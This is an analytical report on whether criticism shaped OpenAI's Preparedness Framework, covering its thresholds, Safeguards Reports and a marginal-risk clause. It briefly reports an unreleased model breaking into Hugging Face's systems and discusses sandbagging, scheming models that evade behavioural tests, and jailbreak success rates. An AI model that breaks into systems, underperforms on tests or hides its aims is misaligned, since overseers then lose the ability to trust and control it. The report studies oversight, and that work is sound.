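# Did criticism change how OpenAI prepares for dangerous AI capabilities?

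## The Preparedness Framework, its critics and the tests for influence

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has a written policy called the Preparedness Framework for deciding when an AI model is too dangerous to release without special protection. It issued a beta version in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025, and announced another rewrite in August 2026. Over the same period, former employees, researchers, journalists, campaigners and legislators criticized the policy and the way OpenAI applied it. Some of what they asked for later happened, but it is harder to establish whether their criticism was the cause, because OpenAI was also responding to new laws, competitors, accidents with its own models and its own commercial plans.

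### How the framework works

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only very large harms, meaning those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its three "Tracked Categories" of capability are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI also studies "Research Categories", which it does not yet track. One of them is sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use.

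Each tracked area has two thresholds: High, for models that significantly widen an existing route to severe harm, and Critical, for models that open an unprecedented one. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with only basic technical training real help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole production cycle through connected equipment without human involvement. OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying a High model, and also during development for a Critical one, whether or not it plans to release the model. In April 2025 the company had not yet determined what safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model, so its rule in all three areas was to halt further development until it had.

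The process begins with tests of every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, much more capable agents even if only staff will use them, and existing models whose conditions of use change a great deal, for instance when OpenAI lets customers retrain them. Staff run automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed a threshold. They test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its strongest settings, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

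The results go into a Capabilities Report, which staff send to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which involves slower work such as expert attempts to break the model, laboratory studies or assessment by an outside organisation. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group uses the Safeguards Report to judge whether the protections reduce the risk enough. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the protections work, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release.

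All of this is advice, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and can decide without consulting the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. For major deployments, OpenAI also promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks necessary.

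OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, is the baseline for judging what changed. It aimed to prevent "severe harm or death of many individuals", including from existential risks, but did not specify a number of deaths. OpenAI (2023) presented the framework as a living document. The beta differed from version 2 in several other ways.

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
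|---|---|---|
| Areas covered | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high and critical, scored before and after protections | High and Critical |
| Condition for release | A score of medium or lower after protections | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
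| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results, at intervals chosen by the Safety Advisory Group or on request | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, when available and feasible |
| Safety drills | Yearly, as a recommended minimum | A lower priority, in favour of continuous attempts to break the safeguards |
| Final decision | Leadership; the board can reverse it | Leadership; the board can reverse it |

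The bottom row, on who decides, did not change. Both versions contain nearly the same sentence denying the Safety Advisory Group any power to "filibuster". The board's position weakened slightly, because version 2 omits the beta's promises to give it a monthly report and to send it documents without being asked. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on the beta, welcomed the separate thresholds for release and for further training but asked whether the right people would be making the decisions. That was a fair question, since the board had dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive, only weeks earlier. A critic could therefore, in principle, persuade OpenAI to add tests, reports and publications without any change in who decides.

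### The critics and the order of events

Among OpenAI's critics, former employees have had the most inside knowledge. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on the control of future AI systems, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, accused the company of "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI first, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Twelve former employees later filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Fortune (2025) reported.

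Policy researchers and evaluators who test models independently of the developer tend to make narrower complaints, often about a single clause or a missing test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a close reading of version 2, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how it would respond to Critical capability. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected to the design itself, because the policy covers only dangers that someone has already named and can measure.

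Journalists mostly publish what insiders tell them, but they also make accusations that OpenAI rejects. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI replied that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Campaign groups collect material and use it to demand changes. Nolan (2025) described "The OpenAI Files", in which two nonprofit watchdogs drew on legal documents, press coverage and insider accounts to call for reform of the company's governance. Of these groups, only legislators can compel companies to act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made some voluntary practices mandatory.

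The main criticisms, outside events and OpenAI moves from December 2023 to the start of December 2026 run as follows.

- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes the beta framework.
- 17 May 2024: Leike criticises OpenAI's safety culture; the news site Vox exposes its exit contracts.
- 23 May 2024: OpenAI releases most former employees from their promises not to criticise it.
- June 2024: Current and former employees protest publicly against confidentiality agreements.
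- 11 April 2025: Twelve former employees file their brief in the Musk case.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI publishes version 2 of the framework.
- April 2025: OpenAI withdraws an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users.
- May 2025: OpenAI opens the Safety Evaluations Hub, a public web page of test results.
- June 2025: Two watchdog groups publish "The OpenAI Files".
- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
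- May 2026: OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework, on compliance with California and EU law.
- Summer 2026: An unreleased OpenAI model breaks into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- 7 August 2026: In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company states that it cannot rule out Critical capability in Astra, a forthcoming model.
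- 18 August 2026: OpenAI describes a two-week pause in some training and plans to revise the framework.
- 1 September 2026: In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company designates Astra its first Critical model.
- 16 September 2026: OpenAI discloses six more safety incidents and a new internal reporting process, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.
- 28 September 2026: OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out early guidelines for structured safety arguments before training continues.
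- 18 November 2026: OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes its safeguards from training to release.

### What would count as influence

A criticism influenced a change if, without it, the change would have come later, been weaker or not come at all. An announcement that follows a complaint in this list was not necessarily a response to it. We can't observe what would have happened in 2024 without the Vox story, so the evidence has to be indirect.

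The first test is whether the criticism came before the change. "The OpenAI Files" appeared in June 2025, so it cannot have shaped version 2 of the framework, published that April, however much the two documents have in common. But publication dates can mislead, because a critic may have made the same point privately months earlier.

The more closely OpenAI's action matches what a critic asked for, the stronger the evidence that the critic influenced it. If an organisation asks for greater transparency and OpenAI publishes something, the match is almost no evidence, because nearly any publication would satisfy the request. Coincidence is a poor explanation, however, if the organisation asks OpenAI to let outsiders test a model for a stated number of weeks before release and OpenAI adopts that number.

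OpenAI sometimes acknowledges outside help. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it credited its own testing, "insights from external experts, and lessons from the field", and thanked external researchers and industry peers. This shows outsiders had some part in version 2, but the acknowledgement doesn't identify any critic or demand, and a company would probably write something similar in any case.

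The resources a change requires and how long it lasts help to show whether it was real. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. A company is unlikely to use that much computing for appearances alone, though this doesn't establish who or what prompted the change. The beta framework's commitment to yearly safety drills lasted about sixteen months before version 2 gave them lower priority.

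The last test is whether a change has another plausible explanation, and in OpenAI's case it nearly always does. For example, version 2 was criticized for leaving the response to Critical capability blank. By September 2026 OpenAI was setting out safeguards for a Critical model, so the change came after the criticism and addressed it. But OpenAI had already said in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and a model then reached it. That plan and the progress of OpenAI's models would explain the change even without outside criticism.

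### Process tracing

Political scientists use process tracing to weigh such evidence within a single case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as "the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence" in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. Diagnostic evidence is evidence that one explanation predicts more strongly than its rivals do. Collier also insists that explaining a change requires good, plain descriptions of the situation at several moments, which is why the exact wording of the beta matters in arguments about version 2.

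Collier's account uses four tests from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. The two most useful here are the hoop test and the smoking-gun test, which work in opposite ways.

An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain possible, but passing does not confirm it. The order of events is one such test. A criticism made after a decision did not cause it, while an earlier one may or may not have.

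The smoking-gun test is named after the suspect found holding a recently fired pistol. Passing it strongly supports an explanation, but failing it weakens the explanation only somewhat, because guilty people often get rid of the gun. An internal memo that read "we are doing this because of the employees' letter" would pass the test. The absence of such a memo would prove little, since companies rarely write them and more rarely publish them.

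The remaining two tests are the weakest and the strongest. A straw in the wind, such as a vague resemblance between a demand and a policy, changes the judgment only slightly. Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and rules out the others, but evaluators rarely have any, according to BetterEvaluation, a reference site on evaluation methods. Collier warns against treating the four categories rigidly, and in a 2019 addendum recommends newer work that replaces them with degrees of strength.

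The same addendum, *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011), a companion to Collier's article, distinguishes rival explanations that exclude each other from those that work independently towards the same result. In the second situation, evidence for one explanation is not evidence against the other. This matters for OpenAI because proof that SB 53 obliged it to publish something would not show that critics had no effect on the timing or the content.

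The strength of evidence can be expressed in numbers. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for OpenAI. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a given criticism influenced a given change, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how likely that evidence would be if the criticism had influence, divided by how likely it would be if the criticism had none.

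The change comes soon after the criticism. If such timing is three times as likely with influence as without it, the odds of influence rise from 0.25 to 0.75. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the chance of influence is now about 43%, a little less than even. Then an executive admits that the criticism prompted the change. The observer judges such an admission twenty times as likely with influence as without it, so the odds rise from 0.75 to 15, a probability of about 94%.

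If no admission appears, the estimate falls much less than an admission would have raised it. Suppose companies admit influence in 40% of the cases where it exists and 2% of the cases where it doesn't, which gives the same ratio of twenty. The probability of silence is then 60% with influence and 98% without, so silence multiplies the odds of influence by about 0.61 and the estimate falls from 43% to 31%.

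Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two signs are independent, meaning that the timing does not already account for the admission. If the "admission" is a newspaper's remark that OpenAI bowed to pressure, and the reporter inferred this from the dates, the observer would be counting the dates twice. The second ratio should then be one, and the estimate should stay at 43%. Similarly, five articles that rest on one leaked memo amount to one piece of evidence.

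### The exit contracts of May 2024

Criticism almost certainly influenced OpenAI in one episode, which makes that episode a benchmark for judging the others. It concerned OpenAI's contracts with departing staff, which are not part of the framework but affected who was free to criticise it.

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, wrote that he signed only to keep his equity, and Kokotajlo gave up his to stay free to speak, according to Fortune (2024). Vox reported on the agreement on 17 May 2024, and Altman replied the next day. According to the commentary *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*,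 which presents his reply alongside the Vox report, Altman conceded that the contracts had contained a clause on cancelling equity, denied that OpenAI had ever used it and called the affair one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" as head of the company.

Altman and other executives took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on Wednesday 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI confirmed that it had removed the wording from its standard contract. It also wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from their non-disparagement clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language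 now". CNBC and Bloomberg quoted the same memo, so their reports are not independent evidence of what the reversal contained.

The explanation easily passes the hoop test because the release came six days after the report. The change also closely matches the criticism, since OpenAI withdrew the clause that Vox had exposed. The person in charge publicly responded to the complaint and admitted that it was justified.

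A rival explanation is that OpenAI would have corrected the clause anyway. In a message that Vox obtained and the blogger Hasnain quotes, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the clause dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month before the story. Vox then published company documents signed by Altman and Kwon, which made it harder to believe that the leadership had not known about the clause. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that Altman probably had. Even if Kwon was right, a month had passed without a letter to former employees, and OpenAI sent one less than a week after the story came out. A change that comes sooner because of a criticism still counts as influenced by it, and the link here is direct.

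There is less evidence on whether the change lasted. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, written soon afterwards, noted how few people had publicly confirmed their release. The twelve who signed the court brief in April 2025 were evidently willing to criticise OpenAI openly, which suggests that the release held at least for them. OpenAI also gave up little by dropping a threat that it said it had never carried out. By delaying a model launch, it could lose revenue and a lead over competitors, so critics will probably find concessions of that kind much harder to get.

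### Publicity, decisions and verdicts

A company under attack can change what it tells the public or what it does, and research on consumer boycotts gives a reason to assess them separately. Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Brayden King found in *Keeping Up Appearances* (2013) that firms made more public claims of good conduct after activists announced a boycott, and that the increase was larger when the boycott drew more press attention. A firm protecting its reputation would therefore be expected to make a burst of safety announcements after a bad month, whether or not its decisions had changed.

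OpenAI publishes a great deal. Its *Safety* page listed nine items dated between 7 October and 9 November 2026, including product news, an addendum to a system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) and an account of how the company detects misbehaving models. We can't tell from that count whether any launch went differently. Evidence of changed decisions would be a delayed release, a paused training run, a new test result that can stop a launch, or a person with new authority to refuse approval. Publication can lead to such changes, because outsiders can hold a company to figures it has published, but showing that it did requires separate evidence.

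Each verdict therefore applies to one criticism and one change, on a scale of four steps.

- Direct: a document or a decision-maker names the criticism as a cause. The exit contracts set the standard.
- Probable: several independent signs point to the criticism, and no other explanation fits better.
- Possible: the timing or the content fits, but so do other causes.
- Unsupported: the evidence favours another cause, or the order of events is wrong, as with "The OpenAI Files" and version 2.

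The scale measures public evidence, so it will tend to score private criticism lower than it deserves. An employee who persuades a manager in a meeting leaves no trace that an outsider can find, while a newspaper story is public and dated. For the same reason, an "unsupported" verdict based on missing evidence is weaker than one based on the order of events.

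## Safeguards Reports and what OpenAI took from rival labs

The main new document in version 2 of the framework was the Safeguards Report, in which OpenAI staff argue that the protections around a dangerous model are good enough. The Capabilities Report was largely the old Preparedness Scorecard under a new name. Since the month the beta appeared, critics had questioned how OpenAI checked its protections. But OpenAI credits two competitors, Anthropic and Meta, in its footnotes, so the change is a useful case for separating the influence of critics from that of rivals.

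### What the report contains

Staff start with the plausible ways a launch could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose protections, a way to measure how well each protection works, and a score it must reach. By OpenAI's definition, the finished report has four parts: the routes to harm and the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, an assessment of the remaining risk, and any notable limitations of the information.

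OpenAI treats harm by a malicious user separately from harm by a model acting on its own. For harm by malicious users, staff can rely on three kinds of claim.

| Claim | Examples of protections | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users cannot get dangerous help out of the model | Training it to refuse; filtering dangerous knowledge out of its training data | How often expert attackers succeed for a given amount of resources |
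| Monitoring stops users before they do unacceptable harm | Automated detection, human review, bans | Share of attacks that the monitors catch; time needed to fix a newly discovered attack |
| The people with access will not misuse it | Identity checks, limits on use, special terms for trusted customers | Gradual release to wider groups, with a close watch for abuse |

If a model could help a novice make a known pathogen, staff might argue that it refuses such requests, that a second system blocks most of the harmful answers it still gives, and that only vetted laboratories can use a less restricted version. They don't have to prove all three claims, but the ones they prove must cover every plausible known route to harm.

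For a model that might cause harm by itself, OpenAI lists five possible claims, ranging from the model's inability to carry out tasks alone to limits on its internet access and passwords. In one suggested test, a "canary evaluation", staff check whether the model can get past a deliberately weakened version of the security controls. High capability in cybersecurity, but not in biology, triggers these protections for large-scale use inside the company.

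Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on the site AI Lab Watch, doubted much of this part. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he argued that tests of behaviour cannot give strong evidence that a model isn't scheming, or hiding its aims. A scheming model could take harmful actions so rarely that none occurred during testing.

The Safety Advisory Group then weighs the two reports, along with the danger that other companies' models already pose. Its listed options do not include a plain refusal, even if it finds the protections inadequate, and OpenAI expects the group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

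OpenAI requires protections to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure for how much risk may remain. Stein-Perlman objected that this wording would suit any level of dangerous capability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which appeared a month after version 2, reported that the field had no systematic way to turn tests of protections into estimates of risk. The paper offers a worked example for an AI assistant, based on a five-step process from the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI had therefore begun to require an assessment of remaining risk before there was an agreed method for producing one.

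### The test that OpenAI abandoned

Under the beta, OpenAI planned to run the same capability tests on a model before and after adding protections, and could release the model only if the second score was medium or lower. In the change log of version 2, OpenAI calls this "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model".

To illustrate the flaw, suppose a model correctly answers 80 out of 100 questions about growing a pathogen. After safety training, it refuses most of them and answers five. It still has the knowledge, and a user who finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusals) may recover most of the 80 answers. The second score measures how the model responds to someone who asks directly, and a determined attacker would not ask directly.

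The beta was a little better than this example suggests. Staff were to look for the "worst known case" both before and after adding protections, and a conscientious tester could have taken that to include jailbreaks. But the beta did not specify how hard testers should attack or how much success by attackers OpenAI would tolerate.

The second test also had little effect on launches at the time. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, described o3-mini as the company's first model to reach medium risk for autonomy. It still performed poorly on tests of real machine-learning research, an ability required for a high rating. A model that scores medium before protections are added meets the release rule however weak those protections are. In version 2, OpenAI confirmed that until then it had considered its models safe to deploy because of their own limitations.

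OpenAI wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and that it would need protections it could rely on. When it dropped the test, it would soon have had to depend on the result. This gave the company a strong practical reason to find something better, regardless of what its critics wrote.

### Who had objected before April 2025

The harshest description of the old test came too late to have influenced the decision. Stein-Perlman called the test "totally inadequate" on 15 April 2025, the day OpenAI published version 2. He argued that protections usually hold when someone "just ask[s] the question" but fail against jailbreaks. His first response to the beta, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, published in December 2023, described the tests before and after protection without objecting to them. His concern then was that the thresholds for high and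 critical risk were far too high.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz came closer to identifying the problem that month in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He feared that OpenAI would adjust a model against its tests until it technically passed. In an example from OpenAI's sample scorecard, protections reduced a model's political persuasiveness from the level of a newspaper op-ed to that of a low-quality article. If the model had merely learned to refuse political requests, he wrote, the important risk remained. He suggested testing whether it could persuade people to do something harmless, such as keep a gratitude journal, because it could then presumably persuade them of other things. OpenAI acknowledged the same flaw sixteen months later, though Mowshowitz had raised it in passing in a long and mostly favourable review.

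Others asked for better evidence in more general terms. In early 2024 the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, a response to a consultation by the US standards agency NIST, said that confidence in the protections was perhaps the hardest part of such a policy to judge. It noted that no empirical studies showed that they prevented catastrophes, and said that both OpenAI and Anthropic should be more cautious. A January 2024 commentary, also titled *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, called for OpenAI to specify the safeguards that high-risk models would need. Version 2 partly did this by listing possible protections, which OpenAI labelled illustrative.

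The best match is a September 2024 passage in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, where Stein-Perlman wrote that a lab should either assume users can bypass a protection or show that the protection is robust enough to stop them. He added that the lab could take into account its monitoring, access rules and identity checks. The three claims in OpenAI's plan against misuse, published seven months later, are also robustness, monitoring and trusted access.

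This is much more specific than a demand for "more safety", and the order of events is consistent with influence on OpenAI. However, Stein-Perlman was addressing every lab, in an appendix to a post mainly about other kinds of test. He also wrote that his recommendations "aren't novel". If the ideas were already common among specialists, OpenAI's staff could have got them from many places, including their own discussions.

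Some outside experts wanted OpenAI to keep testing protected models. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) urged companies to publish results from before and after protection, and praised OpenAI for doing so with its o1 model. They used a set of chemistry questions to estimate what four models knew, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, so a test of knowledge alone would not have shown that GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%.

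Bowen and colleagues also wanted companies to check whether protections survived deliberate attacks, so their argument is compatible with OpenAI's change. A second round of tests is useful as one piece of evidence about a protected model, but the beta had made it the condition for release.

### What the footnotes credit

OpenAI was unusually open about borrowing from rivals. In its reasons for the update, it wrote that work across the field had given it "greater clarity", and it listed "updated frameworks from industry peers" among the sources. In the attached footnote, OpenAI wrote: "our adoption of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports parallels Anthropic's updated RSP." The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework.

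The word "parallels" most naturally suggests borrowing here, because the footnote illustrates a sentence about what OpenAI had learned from others. On its own, the word could also mean that two companies had the same idea independently. The spelling slightly supports the first reading, since the footnote has "Capability Reports", the term in Anthropic's policy, while OpenAI calls its own document a "Capabilities Report" everywhere else.

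Anthropic had published that policy on 15 October 2024, six months before version 2. Like version 2, it divides the work between a Capability Report on whether a model needs stronger protections and a Safeguards Report on whether Anthropic has put adequate ones in place. Both reports go to senior executives for a decision. For a model that could help people cause catastrophes, Anthropic's staff must map the likely forms of misuse, show that the protections withstand persistent attacks, and show that the company can detect misuse and repair failures quickly. OpenAI's appendix covers many of the same topics, and both companies use the phrase "rapid remediation" for repairing jailbreaks.

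Anthropic's case for deployment must meet all the criteria in its policy, whereas OpenAI lets staff choose among claims and describes its examples as neither definitive nor a checklist. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz likened OpenAI's new safeguards for each risk to Anthropic's rules and called the change "a rather large retreat on the commitments". He conceded that it made little practical difference, because OpenAI could also have released a high-risk model under the beta once it had added protections.

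OpenAI writes in the next footnote that the framework's criteria for deciding which dangers to track "were informed in part by Meta's recent Frontier AI Framework", which Meta had published in February 2025. Meta limited its policy to outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI kept this structure but replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" and added that the risk must be measurable.

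OpenAI copied the "instantaneous or irremediable" condition from Meta, although Mowshowitz had attacked it when Meta proposed it. He opposed OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion, and this condition was the only technical reason he could find for it. He argued that people whom a model had persuaded might no longer want to undo the harm, so even a slow process could be irreversible. OpenAI's borrowing from rivals is therefore not by itself evidence that critics influenced it, since some of the ideas it borrowed were ones critics had rejected.

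### The Seoul deadline and the other labs

So many frameworks may have appeared at about the same time because of a promise made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They promised to define intolerable levels of risk and explain how their protections would keep models below those levels.

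The Seoul promise fits the timing of Meta's framework better than OpenAI's. Meta published its framework a week before the summit in France. OpenAI had already published its beta five months before Seoul, and version 2 came out about two months after the deadline. The commitments also did not require anything called a Safeguards Report. Seoul probably affected OpenAI's text indirectly, by prompting Meta to write the criteria that OpenAI then adapted.

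Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was developing a similar approach. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), published in the same month as version 2, proposes writing a detailed argument for why a set of protections is sufficient, then stress-testing the argument's assumptions. The testers receive extra advantages because real attackers might put in much more effort. The results feed into a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledged, as the May 2025 safety case did, that nobody yet knew how to translate the difficulty of an attack into overall risk.

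OpenAI's own scandals are a poor explanation for its adoption of Safeguards Reports, because Anthropic adopted them first. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had been through anything like OpenAI's exit-contract affair of May 2024. Nobody has measured how much criticism each company received, but if Anthropic made the change under less pressure, OpenAI probably did not need its own critics to push it to do the same.

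The comparison reveals less about the effect of technical criticism, because all the leading labs received it. The Federation of American Scientists criticised Anthropic and OpenAI together, and Stein-Perlman's post of September 2024 ranked the evaluation practices of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic close to one another. This shared criticism could have led them all to change, but so could the progress of their models. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* quotes 2025 warnings from both OpenAI and Anthropic that their systems were close to needing stronger protections. Anthropic activated its stronger protections that spring. Both companies faced the same technical problem within months of each other, so similar solutions are not surprising.

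### From ChatGPT agent to GPT-5

The first launch under version 2 did not test the new protections. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that in April 2025 the Safety Advisory Group decided neither model reached High capability in any tracked area. AI Lab Watch later questioned that decision in *ChatGPT Agent*, pointing out that o3 had outperformed 94% of experts on virology questions related to their specialties and that OpenAI had never explained why the model would not give real help to someone making a biological threat.

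The situation changed in July 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry. *ChatGPT Agent* describes how the company planned to prevent misuse with additional training and a monitor. The same critic still found it unclear how OpenAI interpreted its capability tests, or what result would have caused concern.

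GPT-5 followed on 7 August. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI applied the High rating to gpt-5-thinking, the system's deeper reasoning model, and activated the associated safeguards. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution. The rule in version 2 thus affected a launch even though OpenAI had not established that the model crossed the threshold.

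OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse existing protections with little extra testing, and its framework covers a new launch only if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the launch's risks. This saves work when the models are similar, but a mistake in one report could carry over to several later products.

In a jailbreak test reported in the GPT-5 card, testers inserted known jailbreaks into requests about non-violent crime, and gpt-5-thinking gave an acceptable answer 99.5% of the time. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, someone who tried 200 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and these requests were not about biological weapons, but the calculation shows why version 2 suggests measuring how much effort an attack takes, and why OpenAI also wants monitors that can catch a user who keeps trying.

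Some press coverage overstated how much of this the public would see. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI would release Safeguards Reports alongside new models. OpenAI had promised only to release information about the protections on models beyond the High threshold, and it could redact or summarise that information to protect safety or intellectual property. Even employees are entitled only to a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and only if they ask.

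For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI published system cards that described the kinds of protection it had added and gave selected results. Without the full internal reports, readers could not check whether staff had left out a route to harm, or whether the Safety Advisory Group had accepted an argument despite weak evidence. The Federation of American Scientists had asked in 2024 for most evaluation results and methods to be public, including the protections applied, and OpenAI met that request only in part.

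### Verdict on the Safeguards Report

It is **possible** that criticism influenced this change. Mowshowitz had described a version of the flaw in December 2023, and Stein-Perlman had set out much of the eventual solution by September 2024. But OpenAI named neither of them and credited Anthropic for the pair of reports. OpenAI's own models were also approaching the level at which the old test would have failed. On the same scale, the evidence that Anthropic influenced the form of the reports is direct, or very nearly direct, given the cautious verb "parallels".

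Criticism may also have reached OpenAI through its rivals, as outside ideas had once before. The Federation of American Scientists recounted that ARC Evals, an independent evaluation group now called METR, helped Anthropic write the first version of its policy in 2023. OpenAI's beta had a similar structure, and in it OpenAI recognised other organisations for publishing such policies. But ARC Evals was advising a willing company more than criticising it, and did so a year before Anthropic's Safeguards Reports. Raising the verdict to "probable" would require evidence that critics persuaded Anthropic to introduce those reports, or that OpenAI's drafters were answering a particular objection when they called their old method flawed.

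## The clause on rivals that release dangerous models

Under section 4.3 of version 2, if another company develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable protections, OpenAI may, on certain conditions, require weaker safeguards for its own models. The section is headed "Marginal risk", meaning the danger that one more model adds to the danger that already exists.

OpenAI allowed itself an exception and published the terms, and these two decisions may have different causes. Competition alone could explain the exception. It is harder to explain why OpenAI published the terms, because its leadership already made the final decisions and could rewrite the framework at any time, so the company could have kept the option private.

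### The terms of section 4.3

The clause applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in a tracked category, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI reasons that such a system could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a system, it may adjust the safeguards it requires, but only in that capability area. A rival's poorly safeguarded biology model would therefore not justify weaker protections against hacking. OpenAI must also meet three conditions.

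- It assesses that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to validate this claim.

The summary that OpenAI published the same day mentions only systems that a rival has released, while the framework also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released. The summary also leaves out the promise to share information.

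When a rival releases a dangerous model, OpenAI can adjust the safeguards it requires above the High threshold, but the way it rates its own models doesn't change. In biology, that threshold is defined relative to the tools available in 2021, and this baseline stays fixed however many dangerous models come out later.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a rival starts selling access to a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen. The rival's only protection is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI has a model of similar ability, protected by refusals, identity checks and a monitor that blocks harmful answers. The monitor also blocks many legitimate biologists, who are moving to the rival, so OpenAI wants to switch it off.

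OpenAI first has to confirm the facts rigorously. Its staff can buy access to the rival's model, run their own biology tests and count how often jailbreaks work, but they can't see whether the rival reviews conversations afterwards, bans suspicious accounts or reports them to the police. If the rival keeps the model in-house, OpenAI's staff have to rely on its publications or on leaks. OpenAI does not define rigorous confirmation, and the clause gives outsiders no role in it.

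Some invented numbers can illustrate the overall risk. In this example, a determined attacker has a 40% chance of getting dangerous help from the rival's model and a 1% chance of getting it from OpenAI's, which would rise to 5% if OpenAI removed its monitor. If the two chances are independent, an attacker who tries both models succeeds 40.6% of the time with the monitor and 43% without it. If the rival's model didn't exist, removing the monitor would multiply the attacker's chances by five. The rival's release has made OpenAI's monitor much less valuable, which is the argument for the clause. But OpenAI gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase, and 2.4 percentage points could matter a lot if each success might kill thousands of people.

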